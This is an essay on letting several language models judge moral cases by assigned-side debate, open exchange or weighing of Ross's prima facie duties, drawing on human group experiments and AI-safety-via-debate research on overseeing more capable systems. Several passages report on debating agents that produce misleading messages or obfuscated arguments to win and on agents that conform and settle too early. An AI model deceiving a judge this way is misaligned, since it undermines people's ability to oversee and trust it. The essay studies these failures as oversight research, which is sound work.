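# Debate, deliberation and the weighing of duties when several language models judge moral cases

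## Three ways for several models to settle a moral case

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in writing. When someone asks a model a moral question, it usually gives one answer. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried putting the same question to several models, or several copies of one model, and letting them respond to each other before producing a final answer. According to *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), researchers hoped that several models would reason better together than one alone, and that the method would help supervise models more capable than any human.

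Much of this work uses problems with known solutions, such as logic problems. Moral cases seldom have a solution that everyone accepts, so it is hard to tell whether a group of models has handled one well.

A panel is a set of models that together reach a judgement, and a verdict is the answer that a model or a panel gives. Researchers have three main ways of getting a verdict from a panel. They can assign each model a side to defend, regardless of what it would have answered alone, and leave the decision to a neutral judge, either a person or another model. They can hold an open exchange, in which each model states its own verdict, reads the others and revises its own if it finds reason to. Or they can use weighing, in which the models name the duties that conflict in the case and judge which is stronger. A procedure is adversarial if each participant is told to defend one side or to win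 the other over. Open exchange and weighing are deliberative because the participants work together to find the best verdict, and any of them may change its verdict.

### A promise and an accident

A single case can show how the three ways differ. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, then found that he could help the victims of a serious accident only by breaking his promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) adds that the appointment is for coffee, and that the person on the way to it has taken first-aid courses and can give the victims life-saving treatment until the paramedics come. The question is whether this person, here called Ruth, should stop to help.

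Ross answered yes, as almost everyone would, and wanted to explain why. He thought two existing views were too simple. On Kant's view, as Ross read him, the duty to keep a promise allows no exception to relieve distress, so Ruth would have to walk on. On the view of G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, the only duty is to produce the most good, and the promise matters only through its effects. Against Moore, Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise. Ross doubted that people really believe this when they reflect on it, and held that only a much larger gain could justify breaking the promise.

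On Ross's account, Ruth has two duties at once, and in these circumstances the duty to help is the stronger. He called each a prima facie duty, meaning one that counts for or against an act and would settle the matter if nothing else of moral weight were present, but that another duty can outweigh. Ross apologised for the Latin because it suggests a first impression that closer study might dispel, while he meant something that does not go away. The promise still counts after Ruth has decided to break it, so she should feel some compunction, and she has a duty to make it up to her friend somehow.

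He proposed seven kinds of prima facie duty, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation
- reparation: making good the wrongs one has done
- gratitude: returning the services that others have done one
- justice: seeing that people have happiness in proportion to their merit
- beneficence: making other people better off in virtue, intelligence or pleasure
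- self-improvement: making oneself better in virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence: not injuring others

Later in the same chapter, Ross traced justice and self-improvement back to a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts five basic duties. He held that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to do them good, and that keeping promises, making reparation and showing gratitude normally come before the general benefit. In Ruth's case, the promise would normally come first, but the duty to help outweighs it because the coffee is trivial and lives are at stake.

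Developers commonly aim for AI models that are helpful, honest and harmless. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that these are also prima facie duties, close to beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence, and that they can conflict.

Ruth's all-things-considered judgement is the verdict she reaches after weighing every relevant duty. For each act open to her, she lists everything that makes it prima facie right or prima facie wrong and strikes a balance, then picks the act with the best balance. Helping the victims would do great good but break her promise to meet her friend. Ross saw no general rule for striking the balance. He compared it to judging a poem, since nobody deduces a poem's overall beauty from its particular beauties and faults. He thought people can be certain of the general duties but never of the verdict in a particular case, partly because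 any act will have good and bad effects that the agent doesn't know about.

The political philosopher John Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory of this kind is "but half a conception", since people who weigh the principles differently have no criterion left to argue from. Ross had already replied that his rivals, who recognise several goods, also have no rule for choosing between knowledge and pleasure. That is a fair answer to Moore, but it helps less if someone wants a procedure that different judges could follow to the same result. The builders of a system that weighs duties want such a procedure, so they must either supply the missing rule, and meet the objections to adding duties up, or leave the comparison to the model.

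### Ruth's case under each procedure

With assigned sides, one model must argue that Ruth should keep the appointment, and another that she should stop. Neither may change sides. The model defending the promise has to look for reasons to keep it: the friend relied on her word, the paramedics are on their way, somebody else in the street may know first aid. It must do this even if, asked alone, it would have told Ruth to stop. The judge then reads the arguments and decides. The output is a ruling and a transcript, and the transcript gives no evidence of what either debater would have concluded by itself. Supporters of the method expect each debater to expose the weak points in the other's case, so that the judge sees more than it would alone.

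In an open exchange, no model is assigned a side. Suppose two of three models answer that Ruth should stop, and the third answers that she should keep her promise because help is minutes away. Each then reads the other answers and replies again. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes two forms of this exchange. In the synchronous form, all the models answer at once and see each other's answers only in the next round. In the round-robin form, they answer in turn, so later speakers have already read earlier answers. This can produce an order effect, where the verdict changes depending on who speaks first. The exchange ends when the models agree or after four rounds.

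Each model gives one verdict per round, and the process ends either in a consensus, in which every model gives the same verdict, or in a split that a vote can settle. This record shows which models changed their verdicts and when, but it is harder to establish why. If the third model comes to agree with the other two, the arguments may have persuaded it, or it may have changed its verdict only because the others disagreed with it, which is conformity. If it keeps its verdict, it may have good grounds, or it may only be repeating its earlier answer, which is inertia.

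A model that weighs duties has to describe the conflict as well as give a verdict. In Ruth's case, it would name fidelity to the friend and beneficence towards the victims. It would judge the friend's claim weak, because a coffee is easily moved, and the victims' claim strong, because lives are at stake and Ruth is trained and on the spot. It would conclude that she should stop, and perhaps add that she should ring the friend and apologise. One model can do this alone, but in a panel, a member can also point out a duty that another overlooked or dispute its strength. The output includes the duties, their strengths and the verdict, so a reader who disagrees can find where the disagreement starts. However, the reader cannot tell from the text whether the model reached its verdict from the weights or chose the verdict first and picked weights to suit it. Ross's theory has no rule for getting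 from the weights to a verdict, so it offers no way to check.

### Persuasion and deliberation

The distinction between arguing for a side and looking for the best answer long predates language models. In 1995 the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types: persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information-seeking and eristics (verbal fighting). The types differ in their starting situation, the goal of the dialogue as a whole and the aim of each participant. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reprints the scheme, along with some mixed forms, including debate.

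| Type | Situation at the start | Goal of the whole | Aim of each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion dialogue | Conflicting points of view | Resolving the conflict by verbal means | Persuading the other |
| Deliberation dialogue | A need for action | Reaching a decision | Influencing the outcome |
| Debate (persuasion mixed with eristics) | Conflicting points of view before a third party | Accommodating the conflicting views | Persuading or influencing each other and the third party |

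Suppose two people are advising Ruth by phone, and the one who favours stopping learns that the paramedics are a minute away. In a persuasion dialogue, this adviser has a motive to keep quiet, since the news helps the other side. A deliberation dialogue has no opposing sides, so the adviser has no such motive and can tell Ruth what she needs to know.

Deliberation can end without agreement. In *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons define it as an attempt by two or more participants to agree on an action, but Walton and Macagno note that an authority may make the decision without everyone's consent.

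A panel with assigned sides and a judge best fits the row for debate. Open exchange and weighing are closer to deliberation, but fit it only loosely. In this scheme, deliberation is about choosing an action, which suits Ruth's case but not a panel that has to decide who was in the wrong in a finished quarrel. An exchange can also change type. For example, three models may begin to defend their verdicts once they have written them down. Walton and Macagno call such a change a dialectical shift. They accept it where the new dialogue serves the purpose of the old one, and treat it as a fallacious strategy where one party uses it to prevail. The types are ideals, and Walton says elsewhere that real conversations need not match them exactly.

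### What papers call "multi-agent debate"

Computer scientists use the word "debate" much more freely. In their papers, an agent is an instance of a language model with a role, and "multi-agent debate" usually means several agents reading and answering each other. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its terminology as inconsistent and finds that most designs follow one pattern by convention, open exchange, in which every agent reads every other agent's output word for word and a vote settles the matter.

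The individual papers show this. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses a design that Du and colleagues published in 2023, in which the agents answer a question, read the others' responses, answer again and finally vote. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) has agents work out the role of each player in a logic puzzle. They may freely agree or disagree with one another and then adjust their own answers, and a supervising model breaks ties. An earlier review, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025), defines debaters as agents that take part to reach a consensus, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in a debating society.

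The label "adversarial" can be just as misleading. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) compares a cooperative instruction, which tells models to look for common ground and concede readily, with an adversarial one, which tells them to attack every position, "including your own", and to agree only when an honest attempt at refutation has failed. A model given the adversarial instruction may still keep its view or drop it, so it is taking part in an open exchange with a harsher tone. We can infer little from its behaviour about a model that must defend the coffee appointment to the end.

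*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* distinguishes competitive debate from consensus-seeking. It finds that agents competing from opposing positions produce misleading messages to win, while agents seeking consensus filter out informative disagreements and settle too early. A third, collaborative set-up, which encourages agents to be informative and truthful, did better than both on tasks such as finding errors. Those tasks have right answers, so the ranking may not carry over to moral cases, but misleading messages and premature agreement can do damage even where there is no known right answer. When reading any result described as debate, it helps to check whether a model was free to change its verdict and who gave the final one.

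### Measuring a verdict without an answer key

On a puzzle, researchers can count how often the panel finds the solution. Ruth's case is so easy that nearly any procedure would get it right. But if the victim had a sprained wrist and the friend were waiting for a lift to hospital, thoughtful people might well disagree. Researchers then have to use substitutes for correctness, each of which can be misleading.

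Agreement within the panel is the easiest measure to record. One can count the cases that end in consensus or track how the answers converge, as *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) does with the spread of forecasts from round to round. But telling models to concede readily should raise agreement without improving their reasons, and copies of one model may agree from the start because they share the same mistakes.

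Researchers can also compare the panel with people, taking the most common human answer to the same case as the target. Ross gives this some support, since he regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. He added that some of the data are illusory, and that people must give up a conviction when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. Counting answers does not include this step, so when the panel and the majority disagree, researchers cannot tell from the count alone which is wrong.

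Stability under rewording means that the verdict stays the same when the names, the phrasing or the order of the options change but the moral facts do not. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed nine models the past choices of a user who always preferred options that paired one value with one surface feature, for instance non-maleficence in formal language over justice in informal language. They then swapped the pairing and asked which option the user would choose. On average the models followed the value in only 30 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. The models were predicting somebody else's choices, not giving their own moral verdicts, so the figure is a good reason to test for stability but shows only how strongly surface features can influence a model. Stability is also a limited measure because a model can make the same error every time. One that tells Ruth to keep the appointment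 under every wording would get full marks.

Another measure is the range of considerations that a panel names. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* measures the diversity of arguments by the breadth of vocabulary, so a synonym can count as a new argument. Counting distinct reasons by hand would be better, but a panel could still keep adding irrelevant points, because, as Ross saw, any act has indefinitely many true descriptions. For example, a man who returns a borrowed book by post also gives Post Office officials a few moments' work, which has no bearing on whether he did right.

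That leaves the quality of the argument, which a human reader or a judge model scores against set criteria such as clarity or the handling of objections. A skilful argument can support the wrong verdict, and this is likely when sides are assigned, because one debater has to make the best available case for the worse position. In Ruth's case, the better argument might well be the one for going to have coffee.

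## Human groups told to argue and human groups told to agree

Courts give each lawyer a side to defend, while many committees talk until everyone can accept a decision. Researchers have compared these two methods since the early 1970s, using mock trials, business exercises and school lessons. Neither method did better in every experiment, and the differences between the experiments help in judging what to expect from a panel of models.

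### Law students who had to buy their facts

In the adversary system of English and American courts, a lawyer argues for each party, and a judge or jury decides. In an inquisitorial system, the court does more of the investigating. Defenders of the adversary system claim that it keeps the judge from deciding too early, and that lawyers who want to win find more facts. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested both claims.

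In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind gave people an expectation about a case before presenting the evidence. The expectation had less influence on the verdict when two opposed advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. However, this expectation was newly formed, and a moral conviction that someone has held for years may be much harder to shift.

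The claim about finding facts received less support. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a criminal case. Two friends who gambled together, Adams and Zemp, had met in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something towards him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had acted in justified self-defence.

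Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case, using points they believed were worth money. Each fact cost more than the one before. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

The researchers told half the students to advance one party's interests and said that part of their pay depended on winning. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and said that their pay did not depend on the result. They called these roles client-centred and court-centred. They also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

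Client-centred students searched harder than court-centred students only when the facts went against them. With 25 per cent of the facts in their favour, client-centred students bought an average of 24.5 facts if they believed their opponent was court-centred and 27.5 if they believed the opponent was client-centred. Court-centred students in the same position bought 19.0 and 21.5, respectively. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the number bought did not differ significantly between the two roles. This makes sense, because a lawyer who is already winning has little reason to buy more facts.

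Client-centred students passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while court-centred students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. The researchers then paired students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers together.

| Pair of lawyers | 25% of facts found favour the party | 50% favour the party | 75% favour the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both court-centred | about 25% of facts presented | about 50% | about 75% |
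| Both client-centred | about 36% | about 50% | about 64% |
| Only this party's lawyer client-centred | about 33% | about 60% | about 88% |

Two partisan lawyers therefore made an uneven case look more even. Every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 distinct facts on average, with no reliable difference between them, so partisan pairs did not give the judge more information. Lind and colleagues saw a benefit in the shift towards the weaker party, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative. But they also noted that if the early facts do represent the case fairly, the judge gets too weak an impression of the stronger side.

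The students worked in separate cubicles and never answered each other's arguments. The results also cover only what reached the judge, not what a judge would have decided. The experiment provides good evidence about which facts get presented, but little about whether debate exposes bad reasoning.

Taking a side can also change how the advocate sees the case. Client-centred students who faced a client-centred opponent passed on slightly more facts unfavourable to their own client. Lind and colleagues suspected that these students were so keen to win that they mistook some unfavourable facts for favourable ones. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, suggests more broadly that an adversarial role biases lawyers towards their own side, both in how they interpret evidence and in what they come to believe. If so, a lawyer's sincere opinion after a trial is poor evidence of what the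 lawyer would have thought without a client.

### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that a single neutral investigator working for pay can be harder to motivate than two partisans, but the mock trial had no such investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends their model.

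Suppose a town must decide whether to widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to widen it, and there may be a good reason to narrow it. Each reason exists with probability α, independently of the other. If only one exists, the town should act on it. If neither exists, or if both exist and cancel out, the town should leave the road alone.

Looking for one of these reasons takes effort K. If the reason exists, the searcher finds proof of it with probability q, so a search succeeds with probability x = αq. The town can make pay depend only on the decision, because it cannot verify how hard anyone has worked or write a contract that depends on the evidence.

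Consider one investigator, who receives w if the town widens or narrows the road and nothing if the town leaves it alone. Paying for no change as well would not help, since the investigator could earn that money by doing nothing. Searching for both reasons leads to a change only if exactly one search succeeds, so the expected gain is:

2x(1 − x)w − 2K

Searching for only one reason gives:

xw − K

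The investigator will search for both only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which requires:

w ≥ K / [x(1 − 2x)]

As x approaches one half, the required payment grows without limit. If x is one half or more, no payment is enough. A second discovery would cancel the first, so the investigator would lose the reward by being thorough.

Now suppose that the town hires two advocates, one to look for a reason to widen the road and the other for a reason to narrow it. Each receives w only if the town takes her side. She wins if her search succeeds and the other advocate's fails, so she will search if:

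x(1 − x)w ≥ K

The town can therefore offer K / [x(1 − x)]. Each advocate's expected pay is then K, which just covers her effort.

For example, suppose x is 0.4 and each search costs £1,000. The single investigator needs a reward of £12,500, and the town pays £6,000 on average for work that costs £2,000. Each advocate needs a reward of about £4,170, and the town pays the two advocates a total of £2,000 on average, a third as much for the same evidence.

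This argument is about laziness rather than honesty. It assumes that searching takes effort, that pay depends on the decision, and that nobody can forge or hide evidence. The law students' behaviour suggests that the last assumption is optimistic when an advocate might find facts that help the other side.

Beniers and colleagues complicate this result by dividing the search into two periods. If the advocate for widening finds proof in the first period, the advocate for narrowing can at best have the road left alone, so she will stop looking unless the town pays her for that outcome too. But then she might collect the payment without working, so the town has to offer more to keep her searching. If the advocates search one after the other, the town can set the second advocate's pay according to what the first has found. This avoids the extra cost but makes the decision slower or the search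 less thorough.

### Business groups with a built-in critic

Management researchers have studied a milder kind of assigned disagreement. In devil's advocacy, part of a group proposes a plan and another part criticises it without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the second part starts from opposing assumptions and proposes a rival plan. In both methods, the whole group then settles on a plan. Researchers usually compare these groups with consensus groups, whose members discuss the problem freely until they can all accept a plan.

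David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the three methods in 1986. Groups using either form of built-in conflict made better recommendations than consensus groups, but members of consensus groups were more satisfied.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, looked for an explanation in how well groups used their members' abilities. Groups with built-in conflict produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than the average of their members working individually. A group could meet this fairly low standard just by adopting its best member's plan. Business strategy seldom has one right answer, so "better" depends on someone's assessment of the plan, as it would for a moral verdict.

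The satisfaction result is less secure, since people do not always dislike built-in conflict. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a simulation game about running a company. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning than either of the other methods, and this time its participants were also the most satisfied. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995) found that groups communicating by computer were more satisfied with the process than groups meeting in person, though not with the outcome. People may mind built-in conflict less when it is in writing.

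A plausible reason for the better decisions is that a consensus group can stop at the first plan nobody objects to, while a devil's advocate has to object even if everyone likes the plan. Unlike a lawyer, the devil's advocate does not have to win, and can accept a good answer to the objection and help choose the final plan.

### Pupils who argued to win or to agree

Classroom research suggests the opposite. *Deliberation versus Dispute* (Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert, 2009) studied 12-year-olds at a public school near Tarragona, Spain. Over eight science lessons, the pupils learned about energy and climate change and considered three dilemmas, such as which energy source the city should choose as its population grew. The researchers told 31 pupils to persuade a partner and 34 to reach a consensus with a partner. Another 35 worked alone for the same amount of time.

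The researchers asked the pupils for their opinions before each discussion and paired those who disagreed, rather than assigning sides. Pupils in both discussion groups therefore had an opponent, but the two groups had different goals for the conversation.

Before and after the lessons, the pupils answered factual questions and wrote an essay recommending an energy plan. All of them were asked to set out the main advantages and disadvantages of each energy source in the essay. The table gives average scores out of ten.

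| Group | Facts, before | Facts, after | Essay, before | Essay, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to persuade | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Told to reach consensus | 1.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Worked alone | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The consensus group wrote significantly better essays than the persuasion group. It also scored higher on facts, but not significantly so. In one of the clearest contrasts, 22 of the 34 consensus pupils (65 per cent) admitted the limits of their own proposal, against 12 of the 31 persuasion pupils (39 per cent). The groups did not differ significantly in pointing out the faults of the energy sources they rejected, which is what one would expect if arguing to win trains people mainly to attack.

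The conversations suggest how this happened. Pupils told to persuade made more than twice as many bare assertions, such as "I'm right and that's all", as those told to agree (an average of 4.45 against 2.11). In one persuasion dialogue, a boy defending nuclear power and a boy defending fossil fuels cited acid rain and radioactive leaks against each other until both said they would not change their minds. In a consensus dialogue on the same choice, the two boys agreed that both options were harmful and considered wind power instead. When one objected that wind farms destroy woodland, the other proposed building them where there were no trees.

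Felton and colleagues describe four ways of responding to a counterargument. A speaker can dismiss it, grant it but move on to another point, adjust the original position to fit it, or abandon that position. Someone seeking agreement can use all four, but someone who has to persuade a partner can use only the first two without changing their own position.

The essay task rewarded pupils for discussing both sides, so the scoring favoured the consensus group, and the researchers did not report how many pupils changed their minds. In *The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse*, Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues compared 31 pairs told to persuade with 34 told to reach consensus. The consensus pairs scored higher on five of six argument patterns that included a rebuttal. This supports the earlier result, but the research team and the numbers 31 and 34 overlap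 with the earlier study, so it would be unwise to count it as fully independent support.

The business and classroom results can both be right. Every pupil had a partner who disagreed, whereas everyone in a business consensus group might have agreed unless the group had a devil's advocate. Telling pupils to win seems to have stopped them from making use of the disagreement. On this reading, disagreement improves a decision as long as the participants are free to concede. This remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied both the amount of disagreement and the freedom to concede.

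### Is a moral conflict a dispute of fact or of interest?

Another possibility is that different disputes need different procedures, as Thibaut and Walker argued in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978). *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) summarises their view that legal procedures aim to establish the truth and to do justice between the parties. A "cognitive conflict" is mainly about what is true, such as whether a bridge collapsed because of bad steel, while a "conflict of interest" is mainly about how to divide something justly, such as how much of the repair bill each owner should pay.

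Thibaut and Walker recommended settling disputes about truth with an inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral third party controls the investigation and makes the decision. For conflicts of interest, they recommended letting the parties present their own cases before a third party decides, because a just division depends on each party's circumstances, which the parties usually know best.

Ruth's choice between meeting her friend for coffee and helping the accident victims has features of both. Her two advisers have nothing to gain from her decision and want her to do the right thing. If there is a right answer, as Ross believed, they are in much the same position as two engineers who disagree about the bridge. The engineers can inspect the steel, but once everybody knows the facts of Ruth's case, no further inspection will settle whether the friend or the victims have the stronger claim.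 The friend and the victims also have interests at stake, and one side has to lose something.

People disagree about whether moral questions have true answers, so the choice of procedure should not depend on settling that first. It is more useful to divide the case into separate questions. A neutral investigator could settle the factual question of whether the paramedics are a minute away. How much the friend's claim should count against the victims' is closer to the kind of question on which Thibaut and Walker wanted each party to be heard.

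Even there, the fit is poor. They let the parties present their own cases because the parties know things the judge does not. A model assigned to speak for Ruth's friend is given the same few sentences as every other model on the panel. It can suggest why the appointment might matter, but it cannot report, for example, that the friend has had a terrible week and needs company.

### Five predictions for panels of models

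The human experiments suggest five predictions. Each depends on a condition that held for people and may not hold for language models.

1. Assigned sides will bring out more considerations in favour of the weaker side, but not many more in total. In the mock trial, this depended on effort and stake, since facts cost points and client-centred students believed that they would earn more by winning. Models mostly fail this condition. A typical moral case comes as a fixed text with no further facts to buy, and a model that writes another paragraph gives up nothing it could have kept. Developers can supply something like a stake by training a model with rewards for winning, but an instruction to defend a side does not do this. If the effect appears anyway, the instruction alone must be causing it. It could even be larger than in people, because debaters often get equal space however weak their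 side is.

2. Models in a deliberative procedure will qualify their verdicts and admit weaknesses more often than models with assigned sides. The classroom result depended on partners who really disagreed and were free to concede. Researchers can easily give models the freedom to concede. Real disagreement is harder to arrange among copies of one model. For a fair comparison, researchers would also have to ask a model with an assigned side for its own verdict before and after the debate. The research on lawyers suggests that the second answer may lean towards the side it had to defend.

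3. Panels told to agree will reach consensus more often, but will examine their verdict less thoroughly unless some members start out disagreeing or have the job of criticising. In people, part of the reason is social pressure, as members of a committee want to get on with colleagues whom they will see again next week. Models have no such colleagues. They do learn from text written by people who felt that pressure, however, and developers often train them further on human ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Conformity could therefore appear in models without the cause it has in people. An assigned critic may help, at the price of some objections that no member would have raised sincerely.

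4. A judge who hears two assigned sides will rely less on its initial view, but will also see one-sided cases as closer than they are. This depended on having an effective advocate on each side. When only one of the two law students was partisan, the evidence shifted by about ten percentage points towards that student's client. The same could happen if a model's safety training makes it defend a repugnant position half-heartedly while its opponent argues with full force. Models also differ from a courtroom in how much the participants may share. If the judge and both debaters are copies of one model, none of them may notice a duty that the model tends to overlook, and the debate will not correct that bias. Open exchange carries a risk of its own, since discussion can push a whole group the same way, as when people become readier in groups than alone to accept harming some to benefit more.

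5. Assigned sides will help more when a case turns on whose claim is stronger than when it turns on what happened. This is the least secure of the five. Thibaut and Walker's recommendation depended on parties who had a stake in the outcome and private knowledge of their own circumstances, and models on a panel normally have neither. Their case for a neutral investigator weakens too, because a model that has only a written description cannot go and question a witness. If the description leaves out whether Ruth's friend was waiting for a coffee or for a lift to hospital, the most useful thing any member of the panel can do is ask.

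## Two models argue assigned sides before a judge

The proposal that AI systems should argue opposed sides before a judge comes from research on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote that people can show a system how to do an easy task and can often recognise a good answer to a task they could not do themselves, but that some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. They proposed rewarding a second system for pointing those flaws out.

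### The debate game

Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to attack weaknesses in the other's case.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. The agents would play many games against each other, and people could then use a trained agent's first answer without running a debate. The researchers who later applied debate to moral questions skipped the training and had existing models argue, so their experiments do not test the original proposal directly.

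Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind again. It follows a single line of argument, so neither agent lists Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. If both agents are strong, each picks the line most likely to win, so the result is evidence about all the lines they left out.

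Another example shows how a weak judge could settle a question too large to check directly. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to 1,024. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but cannot test them all. So Alice gives a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong. Alice splits that half again, and Bob chooses again. After ten halvings, a single number is left, and the judge tests it. If Alice's original total was right, Bob has no winning move.

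In mathematical terms, let H be the judge, a procedure that quickly answers yes or no to a question q. If one agent makes a statement x and the other replies with y, Alice can win whenever this is true:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes

In words, there is a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer. With enough turns, the game covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because it assumes perfect play, which they do not expect real training to achieve.

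Whether the debate game works with real judges depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one setting to another.

### When both sides tell the truth

The argument for trusting the winner depends on three premises: a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, the opponent can expose it, and the judge can follow the opponent's reasoning. These premises are plausible for claims about prime numbers, but less so when the two sides agree on the facts and disagree only about how much those facts matter.

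In the harder version of Ruth's case, the accident victim has a sprained wrist and Ruth's friend is waiting for a lift to hospital. One model argues that Ruth should stop, and the other argues that she should drive on. Both describe the injury and the promise accurately, so neither has a lie to refute.

One of the two conclusions may still be false, as Ross would have thought, but a debater can defend a false conclusion here without saying anything false in the steps leading to it. If the models keep narrowing their disagreement, as Alice and Bob did, they end up disagreeing about whether a promised lift to hospital outweighs a sprained wrist. The judge has no test for that and can only go by its own sense of which is stronger. The holiday debate also ended with the judge's own preference, but that preference could settle the question because the judge was the one going on holiday.

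The prime-number game does not solve this problem, even though it settles a sum and a moral balance looks like a sum of reasons. The game works because the judge can check any single item in the sum, but Ross's duties come without numbers, and he denied that there was a general rule for comparing them. A judge who follows one line of argument may also misjudge an act supported by many small considerations, none of which would be decisive alone.

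Debate can still remove bad reasons. If the model defending the friend claims that nobody else at the scene can help, the other can point to the paramedics. If it claims that promises always come before minor injuries, the other can offer the counterexample of a promise to have coffee. A judge who would break that promise to help someone with a minor injury has learned that the principle was too broad. The first premise therefore holds for some steps in a moral argument, though not for the final comparison.

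The second premise has caused trouble even on technical questions. A debater can make an argument so long or tangled that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and the opponent's failure to rebut it does not show that it is sound. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the original framework assumed an honest agent who could simulate an exponential number of computing steps. They designed versions in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest agent uses exponentially many.

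This matters little in Ruth's case, because each argument takes only a few lines. A more serious obstacle is that both models have only the same short description. Irving and colleagues observed that there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. There is similarly no point in debating whether Ruth's friend could take a taxi, because the description doesn't include that information.

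The third premise is too weak for a moral debate. Any judge can follow an argument about a promise and a sprained wrist, but a judge who has always put promises first may follow every word and remain unmoved. A moral debate needs the judge to give each reason its proper weight, and we would have much less need of the debate if we could rely on that.

### Debates with a right answer

Irving and colleagues reported one small experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only the few pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, and with four pixels from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The debaters could hide pixels but not fake them.

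Later researchers replaced the image with a long text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let debaters read a story and quote from it to a judge who had not read it but could ask questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge questions it. In earlier experiments on the same kind of question, debates of only one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

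In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges reach the right answer, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found similar results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and also tried letting a debater choose its side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the method to claims about COVID-19 and the climate, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs.

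Debate helps in the reading experiments largely because the debaters have the story and the judge does not, so each quotation gives the judge new information. The judge of a short moral case sees the whole case, so a debate can help only through its reasoning. Success on reading questions is weak evidence that it will.

### Debaters who argue against their own answers

In experiments that use questions with right answers, "lying" usually means defending a wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, pointed out that a liar must also believe the claim is false. A debater that sincerely holds a mistaken view might defend it just as well as its opponent defends the truth. The researchers therefore chose questions with no agreed answer and found out what each model would say before making it argue.

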